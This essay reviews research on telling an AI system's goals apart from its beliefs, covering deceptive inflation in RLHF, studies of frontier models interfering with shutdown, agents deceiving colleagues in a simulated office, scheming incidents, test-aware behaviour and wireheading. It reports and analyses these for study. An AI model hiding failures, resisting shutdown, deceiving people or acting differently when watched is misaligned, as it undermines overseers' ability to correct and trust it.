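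Now suppose her assistant has wrongly learned to give each day in transit a reward of 5. By its calculation, a completed trip earns 105 every 100 days, or 1.05 a day, but keeping her in transit earns 5 every day. It therefore keeps her from ever arriving, and she gets −1 a day, the worst average possible.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this model, even a slight confusion between reward and value leads to the worst outcome if the final reward is large enough and chances to set off are rare enough. They have no general theorem for more complicated environments, but they expect similar trouble where people can't often repeat the thing they want and a system can easily prolong the unpleasant step before it. Learning r and V separately would help in principle, but a learner that separates them only approximately might still go wrong, because a slight confusion can be enough.

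### Evaluators who see only part of the behaviour

The person watching the corridor was wrong about what would happen next, but she saw everything the robot did. Evaluators of AI systems often can't see everything the system does. In an OpenAI experiment from 2017, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes mistook a hand in front of the ball for a hand grasping it, and they approved of the wrong behaviour.

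Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave an early formal account of this problem. Their evaluator sees observations o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about which sequence of states s produced them. She then makes softmax choices based on the total reward, or return, that she *expects* given that belief. Standard training assumes that she saw everything. If each sequence of states always produces the same observations, the return that standard training learns for a sequence is

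G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′)

where G is her true return function and o(s) is what she sees when s happens. The system learns to produce behaviour that looks good to her.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads the log. A failed installation prints an error message unless the assistant suppresses it. Suppose success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and not trying 0, and half of all attempts fail. Installing normally is then worth 1 on average, and installing with errors suppressed is worth 0.5. When the evaluator sees no message, however, she doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks the chance of a hidden failure is q, she values seeing no message at −5q on average, so suppressing errors looks to her to be worth 3 − 2.5q. That is more than 1 whenever q is below 80%, so she can train the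 assistant to hide its failures even if she is quite suspicious.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They say it occurs when a policy looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy would, and makes her overestimate its results by more. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

An evaluator can also be too sceptical. Suppose a silent success is worth 6 to her, but a success with a long log that proves it is worth 5, because she would rather not read the log. When the assistant is silent, she thinks there is a 70% chance that it succeeded and a 30% chance that it didn't try, which is worth 0, so she values silence at 4.2. Training then favours the long log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the system gives up real value to stop the evaluator underestimating its performance. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole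 weekly meeting proving how hard she has worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong in the following sense. Suppose the states fully determine the observations. If a policy is best according to standard training but not according to the true return function, and some truly best policy isn't best according to the training, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

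### What remains when the evaluator's beliefs are known

Designers could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view by treating her feedback as a judgement of what she believes happened. In the formal model, this requires knowing B(s | o) for everything she might see. Even then, her feedback may not determine her return function. For example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have suppressed an error. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, the learner can infer only the average of their values. If that average is 6, both may be worth 6, or a success with normal logging may be worth 0 and a success with suppressed errors 12. An assistant that inferred the second pair of values would have a reason to suppress errors, even though its model of her beliefs was correct.

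In general, the *ambiguity* is the set of changes to the return function that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under her beliefs for every observation. Unlike reward shaping, which does not change which policy is best, these changes can make a harmful policy look best.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulated cases in which standard training chose the wrong policy. It led to the best policy in three and failed in the fourth because of ambiguity. The theory had also predicted ambiguity in one of the successes, so they attributed that success to luck. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return function. This is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's finding about errors in the transition model used in inverse reinforcement learning. But it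 applies only where the evaluator's feedback would be enough to determine the return function given the right beliefs.

No real person has a probability for every possible sequence of events inside a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security flaw. To interpret the evaluator's ratings, a learner needs to know which features matter to her, how strongly each feature is actually present in any behaviour, and how strongly she *believes* it to be present in what she sees. The learner then uses her ratings to infer her values, which are the weights she gives to the features.

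In a simplified version of one of their examples, an evaluator rates two pieces of code, both valid and both with a security flaw. She misses the flaw in the first and rates it 3, but notices the flaw in the second and rates it −4. Since she thought the first was valid code with no flaw, validity must be worth 3 to her, and the second rating then implies that a flaw is worth −7. The learner can now correct the first rating to −4, which is what she would have given had she seen the flaw. If the learner had assumed that she noticed everything, it could not have explained why she rated the same combination of features differently.

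Without the second piece of code, her ratings would contain no information about flaws. A reward function that gave flaws +100 would fit as well as one that gave them −7. The learner can therefore cope with an evaluator who makes mistakes, provided that she sometimes recognises each kind of problem. If no evaluator ever notices a certain kind of harm, their ratings can't show how bad they would think it, however well the learner models their beliefs. (It could still learn this from another source, for example if it already knew that the weights of two features were linked.)

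Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible piece of behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believes she has seen in various examples. They also show that the learner's model of her beliefs can be inexact, as long as it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. A more flexible model makes the second requirement harder to meet, because it has at least as much ambiguity as a less flexible one.

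For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a large AI model. A second version of the model would represent the evaluator's beliefs. Researchers could produce it by prompting the model to think like a human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable stage of its training. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and their paper contains no experiments. The approach also seems to require a good deal of trust in the model. It needs a source of information about the flaw that the evaluator missed, and if her feedback is unreliable because the system is more capable than she is, the only such source may be another AI model.

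### Who decides that a belief is false

When the robot in the corridor sets V aside, it rejects the person's belief that the corridor wraps round. That is right in the example, because the corridor ends in a wall and the robot's map shows it. But if the corridor did wrap round and the map were out of date, a robot using the same procedure would infer the same reward function, set V aside and take the long way to the treasure. A more careful learner would treat the person's choices as evidence about the corridor as well as about her goals.

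In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences that people show from their true preferences, meaning those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind for a rational choice. Only true preferences count in his version of utilitarianism. The traveller's wish to be on the nine o'clock train therefore doesn't count, but her wish to reach the meeting does. This seems right, and she would agree as soon as she heard about the cancellation. Similarly, Sam, who mistook wasabi for avocado, is unlikely to want an assistant to order her more wasabi.

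The standard is harder to apply when people dispute the facts. Suppose the traveller always takes the train because she thinks flying does too much damage to the climate. Her assistant has a lower estimate of the damage, concludes that she would fly if she were better informed, and books a flight. She may have the wrong figure, but she may also know something the assistant doesn't, or object to flying for reasons that no figure would change. An assistant that is confident in its own estimate could treat all three cases as the same mistake. In 1958 the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned of this danger in politics, where someone who claims to know what people *really* want can ignore what they say they want, and even coerce them, in the name of their true selves.

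A defender of Harsanyi can reply that he was explaining which preferences matter morally, not giving anyone permission to act on a guess about them. The assistant could tell the traveller what it knows and let her decide, as it did with the cancelled train. If she still refuses to fly, her refusal is good evidence of what she values. Informing her and letting her decide seems the best default, but it isn't a neutral test, because the assistant can influence her answer by choosing which facts to mention, much as the experimenters did in the study of the lottery puzzle.

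A fully informed version of a person may also not want what the actual person needs. If the traveller knew every relevant fact, she would have no use for a timetable, but she needs one now. Philosophers usually avoid this problem by asking what the informed person would want for herself as she actually is. That question makes more sense, but it is no easier for a machine to answer.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that systems should follow informed preferences where possible, but argue that preferences, informed or not, are a poor stand-in for values. A preference ranks one option above another without including the person's reasons, so a system that knows only the ranking can't reliably predict what she would want in a new situation. They think people construct their preferences from richer ideas such as health, beauty or honesty.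 In their account, a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other as far as she can, and then decides.

Sometimes she can't finish weighing her options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who could stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. More facts wouldn't necessarily help, because she may already know what each life would be like. Harsanyi's standard then gives an assistant no preference to serve, but a learner that assigns a single number to each option will infer one anyway.

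This objection matters less for the train. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list travel planning among the narrow tasks in which people are usually willing to trade off cost, time and comfort, and they don't object to learned rewards there. For assistants with a broader role, they propose that the people affected should agree on a standard for what a good assistant does, and that designers should build systems to meet it. That standard could easily require an assistant to report a cancellation before it spends any money. It is harder to say whether the assistant should also challenge a client's beliefs about the climate, and people who disagree about Harsanyi's view would probably disagree about that too.

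Their emphasis on reasons does help with mistaken beliefs. An assistant can't tell which news would change someone's mind just from seeing her choose vegetables. If she has said that she chose them for her health, it can infer that a nutrition study might matter to her and that a new ice cream recipe might not, unless it makes the ice cream healthier.

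## Reading an AI system's goals from its behaviour

People trying to infer an AI system's goals from its behaviour face the same problem as AI assistants trying to infer people's goals. In an example from an online forum, an image classifier answers "no" when shown a blurred photograph of a cat. The program may be a cat classifier that has mistaken the cat for something else, or a dog classifier that has correctly found no dog.

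A sharper photograph of the same cat can help show whether the program is a cat classifier that made a mistake or a dog classifier, because better evidence should correct a mistake without changing the goal. Suppose the two kinds of classifier are equally common. A cat classifier outputs "no" for 20% of blurred cats and 5% of sharp ones, while a dog classifier outputs "yes" for 1% of cats. After the first "no", the program is about 83% likely to be a dog classifier. A "yes" for the sharper photograph would make it about 95% likely to be a cat classifier, while a second "no" would make it about 99% likely to be a dog classifier.

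This calculation treats the two errors as independent, and they may not be. If the cat is a hairless sphynx and the program learned only from furry cats, it may reject the sphynx however sharp the picture is. The second "no" then adds almost no evidence, but an observer who treats the errors as independent will be nearly certain of the wrong answer. A photograph of a dog would be a better test, since only a dog classifier should answer "yes". But no photograph can show whether the program is a cat classifier with a false belief about sphynxes or a furry-cat classifier that makes no mistakes, because both give the same answer to every picture. This is a simple example of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved for policies in general.

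Observers can gather more evidence about a system's goals when the system is a language model, because they can change the text it is given and see whether its behaviour changes.

### A dispute about shutdown

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model had a simple task to finish in an environment that also contained a shutdown mechanism. Several leading models of 2025, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the mechanism to complete the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials, even with explicit instructions not to.

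Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines whether ambiguous instructions, rather than a desire to survive, could explain these models' behaviour. The company's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work, built its own version of an earlier experiment by Palisade Research, where Schlatter and colleagues work. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of easy maths problems and told it partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. If it complied, it could never submit its answers. The team counted any response other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance, even a harmless attempt to submit early.

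| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice appeared | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

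Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. Gemini's written reasoning was consistent with these results. Whenever it failed to comply after an advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress. The team concluded that Gemini was trying to do what the user had asked and was unsure which instruction took priority. Any harm would then be an accident, not a model pursuing its own agenda.

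In the comments under the post, one critic argued that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, an example of what alignment researchers call instrumental convergence. On this view, Gemini did reason that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, but an explicit instruction outweighed that reasoning. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful means to an end, and the critic expects such reasoning to get stronger as models are trained on longer tasks. One of the researchers answered that if a plain instruction reliably sets the priority, developers can put limits on a model at the start of each session. That researcher would worry much more about a goal that the model carried from one session to the next. The critic thought the risk would be much the same if the model worked out afresh in every session that a shutdown was bad for its task.

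Another critic doubted that the advance warning was ambiguous, arguing that someone who has agreed to hand over her pen on request during a maths quiz doesn't hide the pen. The team compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, and a player may reasonably suspect that the announcement is part of the puzzle. The problems were trivially easy and the notice was dramatic, so Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown was the real challenge. A further objection was that Palisade had also tried harder problems, which made almost no difference.

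Three explanations are in play, and they make different predictions about the later conditions.

| | It misjudged which instruction came first | It saw shutdown as an obstacle to its task | It values its own survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority stated | Complies | Complies if obedience matters more | Resists unless obedience matters more |
| Priority stated, model to be wiped | Complies | Complies if obedience matters more | Has more reason to resist |
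| Shutdown after the task | Complies | Complies | Resists unless obedience matters more |

The results count against a strong wish to survive, since the model still complied fully even when it was going to be wiped. It could still have a weak wish to survive that obedience always outweighs, as the team accepts. The results don't distinguish between the other two explanations, which are compatible. Gemini's goal of finishing the maths explains why it had a reason to avoid the shutdown, and its belief about the instructions explains why it thought it was free to do so.

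Schlatter and colleagues' finding is harder to fit into this account. When the Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified instructions, those instructions removed less of the resistance than the team's own did, so wording explains part of the disagreement. But Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user. A model that was merely unsure which instruction had priority should have done the opposite, because the system prompt normally has more authority. The 97% figure shows that an explicit instruction is sometimes not enough, but it doesn't show what the models wanted.

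### Beliefs when the prompt supplies the goal

In the shutdown dispute, researchers had to infer a belief and a goal at the same time. Smolin and Wilder (2026) avoided this problem in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by stating the goal in most of their prompts, much as the tennis study could assume that players want to win. They asked whether a single number, a model's degree of belief about a case, could predict its answers to many different questions about that case.

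The researchers used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, whose players try to discover which of them are secretly werewolves, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one. In the third, social science experiments, the unknown is which of two conditions will produce the higher average result.

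Smolin and Wilder put 16 prompts to the model about each case. Three ask how likely the event is: as a number, as a range and in words. One asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve also specify when the answer should be "yes". Four give a probability threshold, four offer a bet, and four state how many times worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm. A bet that wins r points or loses 1, and a missed case that is r times as bad as a false alarm, both imply the threshold

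t = 1 / (r + 1)

Suppose a model thinks a patient has a 25% chance of kidney disease. It should recommend screening if the threshold is 20%, but not if it is 33.3%. These thresholds correspond to bets that win 4 points and 2 points if the patient has the disease, and lose 1 point otherwise. The model should accept the 4-point bet, which is worth 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 = 0.25 points on average, and decline the 2-point bet, which is worth −0.25. An observer could infer from these decisions alone that the model's belief is between 20% and 33.3%.

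The researchers gave each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1, and assumed that the probability P of a "yes" to prompt j follows

log(P / (1 − P)) = α_j + β_j log(z / (1 − z))

with β_j above zero, so that a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely. This restriction is important, because a single number could encode almost any pattern of answers if the formula were flexible enough. They fitted α and β on some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the answers to some prompts and predicted the answers to the others.

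| | Most capable models | Less capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking two cases by an answer that the observer hasn't seen | Right for 80–95% of pairs | Right much less often |
| Predicting decisions in a new domain or a new form of words | Still accurate | Clearly less accurate than in familiar settings |
| Using one stated probability instead of all the other answers | Keeps over 90% of the predictive power, in the best models | A much poorer guide |
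| The same odds as a threshold, a bet or a cost | Nearly the same decisions | Often more reluctant to bet |

A coin toss would rank half the pairs correctly. Smolin and Wilder compared nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and found that predictability broadly rose with capability. Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one didn't improve the predictions. A single degree of belief therefore seems to describe well how the strongest models answer questions of this kind.

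The study provides less evidence about desires. When a weaker model turns down a bet that its own stated probability favours, it may be risk-averse, or it may have failed to follow the instructions. The strongest models mostly avoid this problem because they act on the payoffs in the prompt, but the experimenters chose those payoffs. The plain decisions come closest to revealing the model's own values. If a model recommended screening whenever its belief exceeded 10%, an observer could infer that it treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless test. Even that weighting might be ordinary medical caution learned from its training texts, rather than a goal it would pursue elsewhere.

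### Guesses and useless keys

These were one-off decisions. In longer tasks, an agent may state a belief and then act against it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that look for evidence in pictures and decide when to answer, with instructions to answer only once the evidence settled the matter. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. After lifting two cups without finding it, an agent writes that cups 2 and 4 are still possible. It should lift another cup, but it may answer "cup 4" instead. Depending on the model and the task, agents guessed like this on 3 to 68% of the turns where they lacked sufficient evidence and had just named several possible answers.

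An observer who saw only the answer would think the agent was sure of cup 4. Another who trusted the agent's written belief might think it cared more about stopping early than about being right. Or the written belief may have had little influence on the action.

Sin and colleagues then rewarded the agents for looking further while several answers were still possible and for answering once they had enough evidence. The agents' rate of guessing while several answers were still possible fell to between 0.1 and 2.2% of turns. After training, their written beliefs were not consistently more exact, and their answers were no more accurate with the same amount of evidence. The training therefore seems to have changed how the agents acted on their beliefs more than it improved the beliefs. Their behaviour doesn't show whether they acquired a new goal or only a new habit.

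Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for signs of a goal more directly. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a complete text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the maze did not significantly affect how well it did, which suggests that it was aiming for the square rather than, say, favouring moves to the right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key every time.

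But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked the key up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It may have wrongly believed that it would need the key, or it may have tended to collect keys whatever it believed. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. This explanation is plausible, but such an association is not quite a belief or a desire.

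### Scheming or malfunction

The same ambiguity also arises with incidents that do harm. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what developers or users intend. They searched the social network X for conversations with AI systems that users had posted between October 2025 and March 2026. After a first screening, an AI model scored 183,420 posts on a scale up to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, and a mundane explanation had to be less plausible. When in doubt, the model had to assume an ordinary error.

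The search found 698 separate incidents, 516 of which scored exactly 5. One scored 8 and none scored 9. Behaviour could qualify by being either misaligned or covert, so the total is not a count of scheming agents. In the incident that scored 8, a volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which included no request for anything like this. The agent may have been trying to force him to accept its code, or it may have been imitating the angry posts people write after such rejections.

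The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, nearly three times as fast as the number of posts that passed the screening. This suggests that more complaining about AI doesn't fully explain the rise, although people may also have been giving agents more work and more freedom. Treating doubtful cases as errors seems right for a cautious count, but it would miss a system that schemed in ways that looked like mistakes.

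*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes two criticisms of tests that search for alarming behaviour: they don't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use, and the behaviour often has a benign explanation. *Model Incrimination* likewise argues that an action alone can't establish bad intent, because a confused model might do the same thing. It proposes that researchers form hypotheses about the cause before deciding what the behaviour means.

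### Changing the situation

*Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that careful changes to the prompt or the environment were by far the most effective way to test hypotheses about why a model behaved as it did. It traces one case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier actions in the transcript, which the researchers had written.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents assign work on behalf of four employees in a simulated office. Alice's agent has access to private messages saying she wants to avoid a colleague, Bob, after repeated harassment. In one version, another colleague asks for a meeting that would give Alice a respectable excuse to miss her first meeting with Bob. When the researchers removed Alice's wish to avoid Bob, agents treated the request as optional and didn't cite it as a reason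 to miss the meeting with him. An agent that does cite it is therefore probably acting on her wish rather than on the scheduling conflict. Because the wish is Alice's, the excuse isn't evidence that the agent itself has anything against Bob.

The method depends on knowing what has changed. The Google DeepMind team's most successful instructions stated which order had priority, but also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it sometimes interpreted accepting a shutdown as doing nothing. Because the instructions made both corrections at once, the 100% compliance doesn't show how much each contributed. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* warns that conflicting orders and hints in the set-up can produce behaviour that looks interesting but is an artefact of the experiment. Palisade's original test contained such a conflict, which makes it weaker evidence of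 a hidden motive, though users will also give real agents conflicting orders.

### What written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Gemini's reasoning suggested what the team should change in its instructions. But written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what produced the action. In the main part of the office experiment, 135 of 140 agents running on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tried to keep their employee away from Bob. When the agent chairing the discussion pressed them for reasons, 107 gave false ones or presented a true but minor consideration as the real reason, though nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

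In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged evidence against a claim and still concluded that the claim wasn't false. When people do this, psychologists call it motivated reasoning. An observer can't be sure whether such an agent believed what it told the others, so Taraz and colleagues judge whether a statement is deceptive by what it systematically leads others to believe, without claiming to know the agent's intent.

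A model's judgement of its own conduct can also depend on whether the conduct is presented as its own. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. When researchers continued the conversation and asked the model whether this had been legitimate, it said yes 80% of the time. When they showed it the whole record as someone else's behaviour, it never said yes. The post calls this rationalisation. The difference is a good reason not to treat either answer as the model's settled view. One reader commented that it casts doubt on the whole idea of a fixed motive, which seems too quick, because people also excuse in themselves what they condemn in others.

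A model's reasoning can also form a belief instead of reporting one. Smolin and Wilder had two models begin reasoning about the same case five separate times, then took five stated probabilities from each beginning. Typically, about half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which beginning they followed. Evidence about one run of a model is therefore only partial evidence about what another run believes.

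### What internal representations add

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Arghal and colleagues trained a separate small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It located the model's position and the goal to within about two squares but often missed walls.

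If this blurred map is what the model believes, some of its mistakes were sensible. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the reconstructed map. An observer who compared the moves only with the real maze might therefore underestimate how consistently the model was pursuing the goal. With only four directions to choose from, though, some wrong moves will suit a wrong map by chance. The real maze also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstruction did. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because the probe had to pick one square for the model and one for the goal, even though the activations were less definite.

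*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes three ways a system can have information. It may *contain* information that someone could recover from its internal states. It may *use* information to decide which conclusions to keep. And it may have information *available* when it judges whether its conclusions are justified. A system can have information in one of these ways but not another, so it may act on something that it can't take into account when it assesses its own reasoning.

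Probes show only that a model contains information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues tried this in preliminary tests. They first replaced activations in a single layer, at the positions where their probe had read the map, and this had no effect. They could alter the model's moves only by intervening in every layer at once, and at other positions in the text. The model may still use the map in a more scattered form, but so far the evidence linking the decoded beliefs to the moves is mostly correlational. Decoding a goal would raise the same question, and the result would be harder to check because researchers couldn't compare it with a diagram of the maze, as they can with a decoded map.

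### When a model thinks it is being tested

One belief can distort almost any experiment on a model's motives, namely the belief that it *is* an experiment. Suppose a system could gain 5 from a forbidden shortcut in real use but would lose 20 if it took the shortcut in a test. If t is the probability it gives to being tested, the shortcut is worth

5(1 − t) − 20t = 5 − 25t

so it will take the shortcut only if t is below 20%. In an artificial test that makes t 90%, it behaves exactly like a system that has no interest in the shortcut. Repeating the test won't help. The testers have to make the situation realistic enough to bring t below 20%, and they can't easily tell when they have managed it.

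Gemini's escape-room reasoning suggests that the same belief can also make a harmless goal look dangerous. A player who thinks that getting round a rule is the point of the game may do so without any wish to disobey. The Google DeepMind team found that, in 33% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. After an advance warning, Gemini failed to comply in fewer runs, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of them. These figures don't show that Gemini believed the notice was part of the challenge, and they cover only the runs in which it didn't comply. If the possibility came up just as often in the other runs, it wouldn't explain why Gemini complied in some runs and not in others.

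An AI agent's false suspicion that it is in a simulation can do harm outside the laboratory. Taraz and colleagues cite an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute about agents acting on the real internet and affecting real people. The agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence to the contrary. Better information might have corrected that belief, but it wouldn't have helped if the agents had known the people were real and didn't care.

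### Whether prediction is enough

Given these difficulties, some people would stop asking what a model really wants. The blogger Beren tentatively suggests that people would be less confused if they talked only about reward functions, value functions and the resulting behaviour. Asking whether an AI "truly cares" about human values may be like asking whether a chess program truly thinks, because no obvious experiment would settle it. A better question is how a system that cares would act differently from one that only imitates caring. *Stated Values, Revealed Habits* similarly recommends describing what tests of AI models measure as habits instead of preferences or values.

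"Habit" suits the useless key better than "desire" does, and it doesn't tempt anyone to assume that a model will pursue the same end by other means. But a list of habits is a poor guide when circumstances change. Someone who had recorded only that Gemini failed to comply in 93% of runs would not have expected the figure to fall to 16% after an advance warning, and to zero once the team had made the instructions clearer still. The hypothesis that Gemini had misunderstood the instructions predicted that clearer ones would help. A behaviourist can accept that hypothesis if the belief it attributes to Gemini is only a device for prediction. Smolin and Wilder treat beliefs in much the same way. They begin from the philosophical view that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by attributing them to it and assuming that it is rational.

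Prediction therefore gives observers a reason to distinguish beliefs from goals. Prediction works less well when observers can't reproduce the conditions that matter. Beren makes an exception for deception, in which a system behaves well to hide what it would do later. Beren thinks some part of such a system must rank outcomes by the hidden values, and researchers would have to examine the system's parts separately to find it. A behaviourist could answer that the deceptive system would still behave differently in some situation. The system that expects a test does, because it takes the shortcut once t falls below 20%. But if testers can't create that situation, they will first see the difference after the system is in use.

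## What the map and territory comparison settles about goals

Beren would look inside a deceptive system for the part that ranks outcomes. Many writers on alignment approach that kind of search by thinking of an agent's beliefs as a map and the world as the territory. The phrase "the map is not the territory" comes from the Polish-American philosopher Alfred Korzybski, who set out his main ideas in a 1933 book and thought that people often confuse words and abstractions with the things they stand for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, used the comparison to explain what makes a belief true. Others have since applied it to goals, though it settles less about goals than about beliefs.

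### Why wanting something is no evidence for it

Yudkowsky's *The Useful Idea of Truth* begins with a test for young children. Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves it to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look when she comes back. Children under about four say the box. Older children say the basket, because they can separately track where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is.

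Yudkowsky then imagines an AI that stores an estimate of whether it is day or night and uses it to predict what it will see through the window. If someone ships its computer to another continent, it may expect a blue sky and see a black one. It can then correct the estimate, but changing the estimate can't change the sky. AI Alignment Forum's *The Map Is Not The Territory* compares wishful thinking to drawing an oasis on a map of a desert because one wants water.

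An expected utility calculation shows the mistake. Suppose a thirsty hiker can walk to a distant well or to a nearby oasis that may have dried up. Reaching the well is worth 2 to her, finding water at the oasis 10, and finding it dry −10. If she thinks the oasis has a 20% chance of holding water, going there is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, so she chooses the well. If thirst raises her estimate to 70%, going to the oasis seems to be worth 4, so she goes there, though the oasis is no more likely to have water. The value of 10 already includes how much she wants the water, so letting her thirst raise the probability as well counts the same desire twice.

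A desire can be evidence for an outcome it helps bring about. A student who badly wants to pass an exam is more likely to pass, because she is more likely to study. But once her teacher knows how well she has prepared, her desire gives him no further reason to expect her to pass.

### Goals that concern the world

Someone who wants her friends to like her usually wants more than the impression that they do. But she can judge whether they like her only from what she has seen and heard, so a sceptic might conclude that she really values the impression.

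A thought experiment from an online discussion tests whether people value only their own impressions. A woman has to choose between two futures. In one, her sister lives well on Mars but can never contact her. In the other, her sister dies and a chatbot with no feelings impersonates her in cheerful weekly calls. Either way, the woman will forget making the choice. If she valued only her own impressions, she would choose the chatbot, but many people would choose Mars without hesitation.

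The sceptic can answer that she chooses Mars because imagining her sister's death hurts, and she wants the pain to stop. That may well be how the decision happens in her brain. But she also imagines the cheerful calls, and they don't make the second future bearable, because her sister's fate is what hurts her. The sceptic in the discussion also complained, fairly, that nobody had asked whether the sister would rather die than live cut off on Mars, but only someone who cared about the sister herself would have a reason to ask.

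The sceptic has confused where an agent computes a value with what the value is about. A weather forecaster does her calculations in an office, but they are about tomorrow's rain. The woman can likewise evaluate a future using only her own picture of it and still care about her sister rather than the picture.

Goals can even concern things that the people who hold them will never observe. Yudkowsky describes a colony ship that travels so far that the expansion of the universe prevents any signal from it ever reaching Earth. The people who launch it will see the same empty sky whether the colonists flourish or vanish. If they valued only their own future observations, they would have no reason to prefer either outcome, and no reason to build the ship unless they enjoyed watching the launch.

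### The delusion box

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would neglect to eat in order to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire. Researchers named wireheading after this behaviour, and use the term when an AI system secures its reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to encourage. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies an abstract version, in which a "delusion box" sits between an agent and the world. At each step, the agent chooses an action and a program for the box. The world produces an observation, the box alters it as the program directs, and the agent receives the result.

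Ring and Orseau consider four agents with unlimited computing power, all modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes | Yes, to show itself the highest reward |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, the sooner the better | Yes, to show itself those observations |
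| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to show itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about |

The argument about the first agent is short. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let p be the probability the agent gives to having a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least p, since the box can show a reward of 1 at every step. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would get the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

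p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

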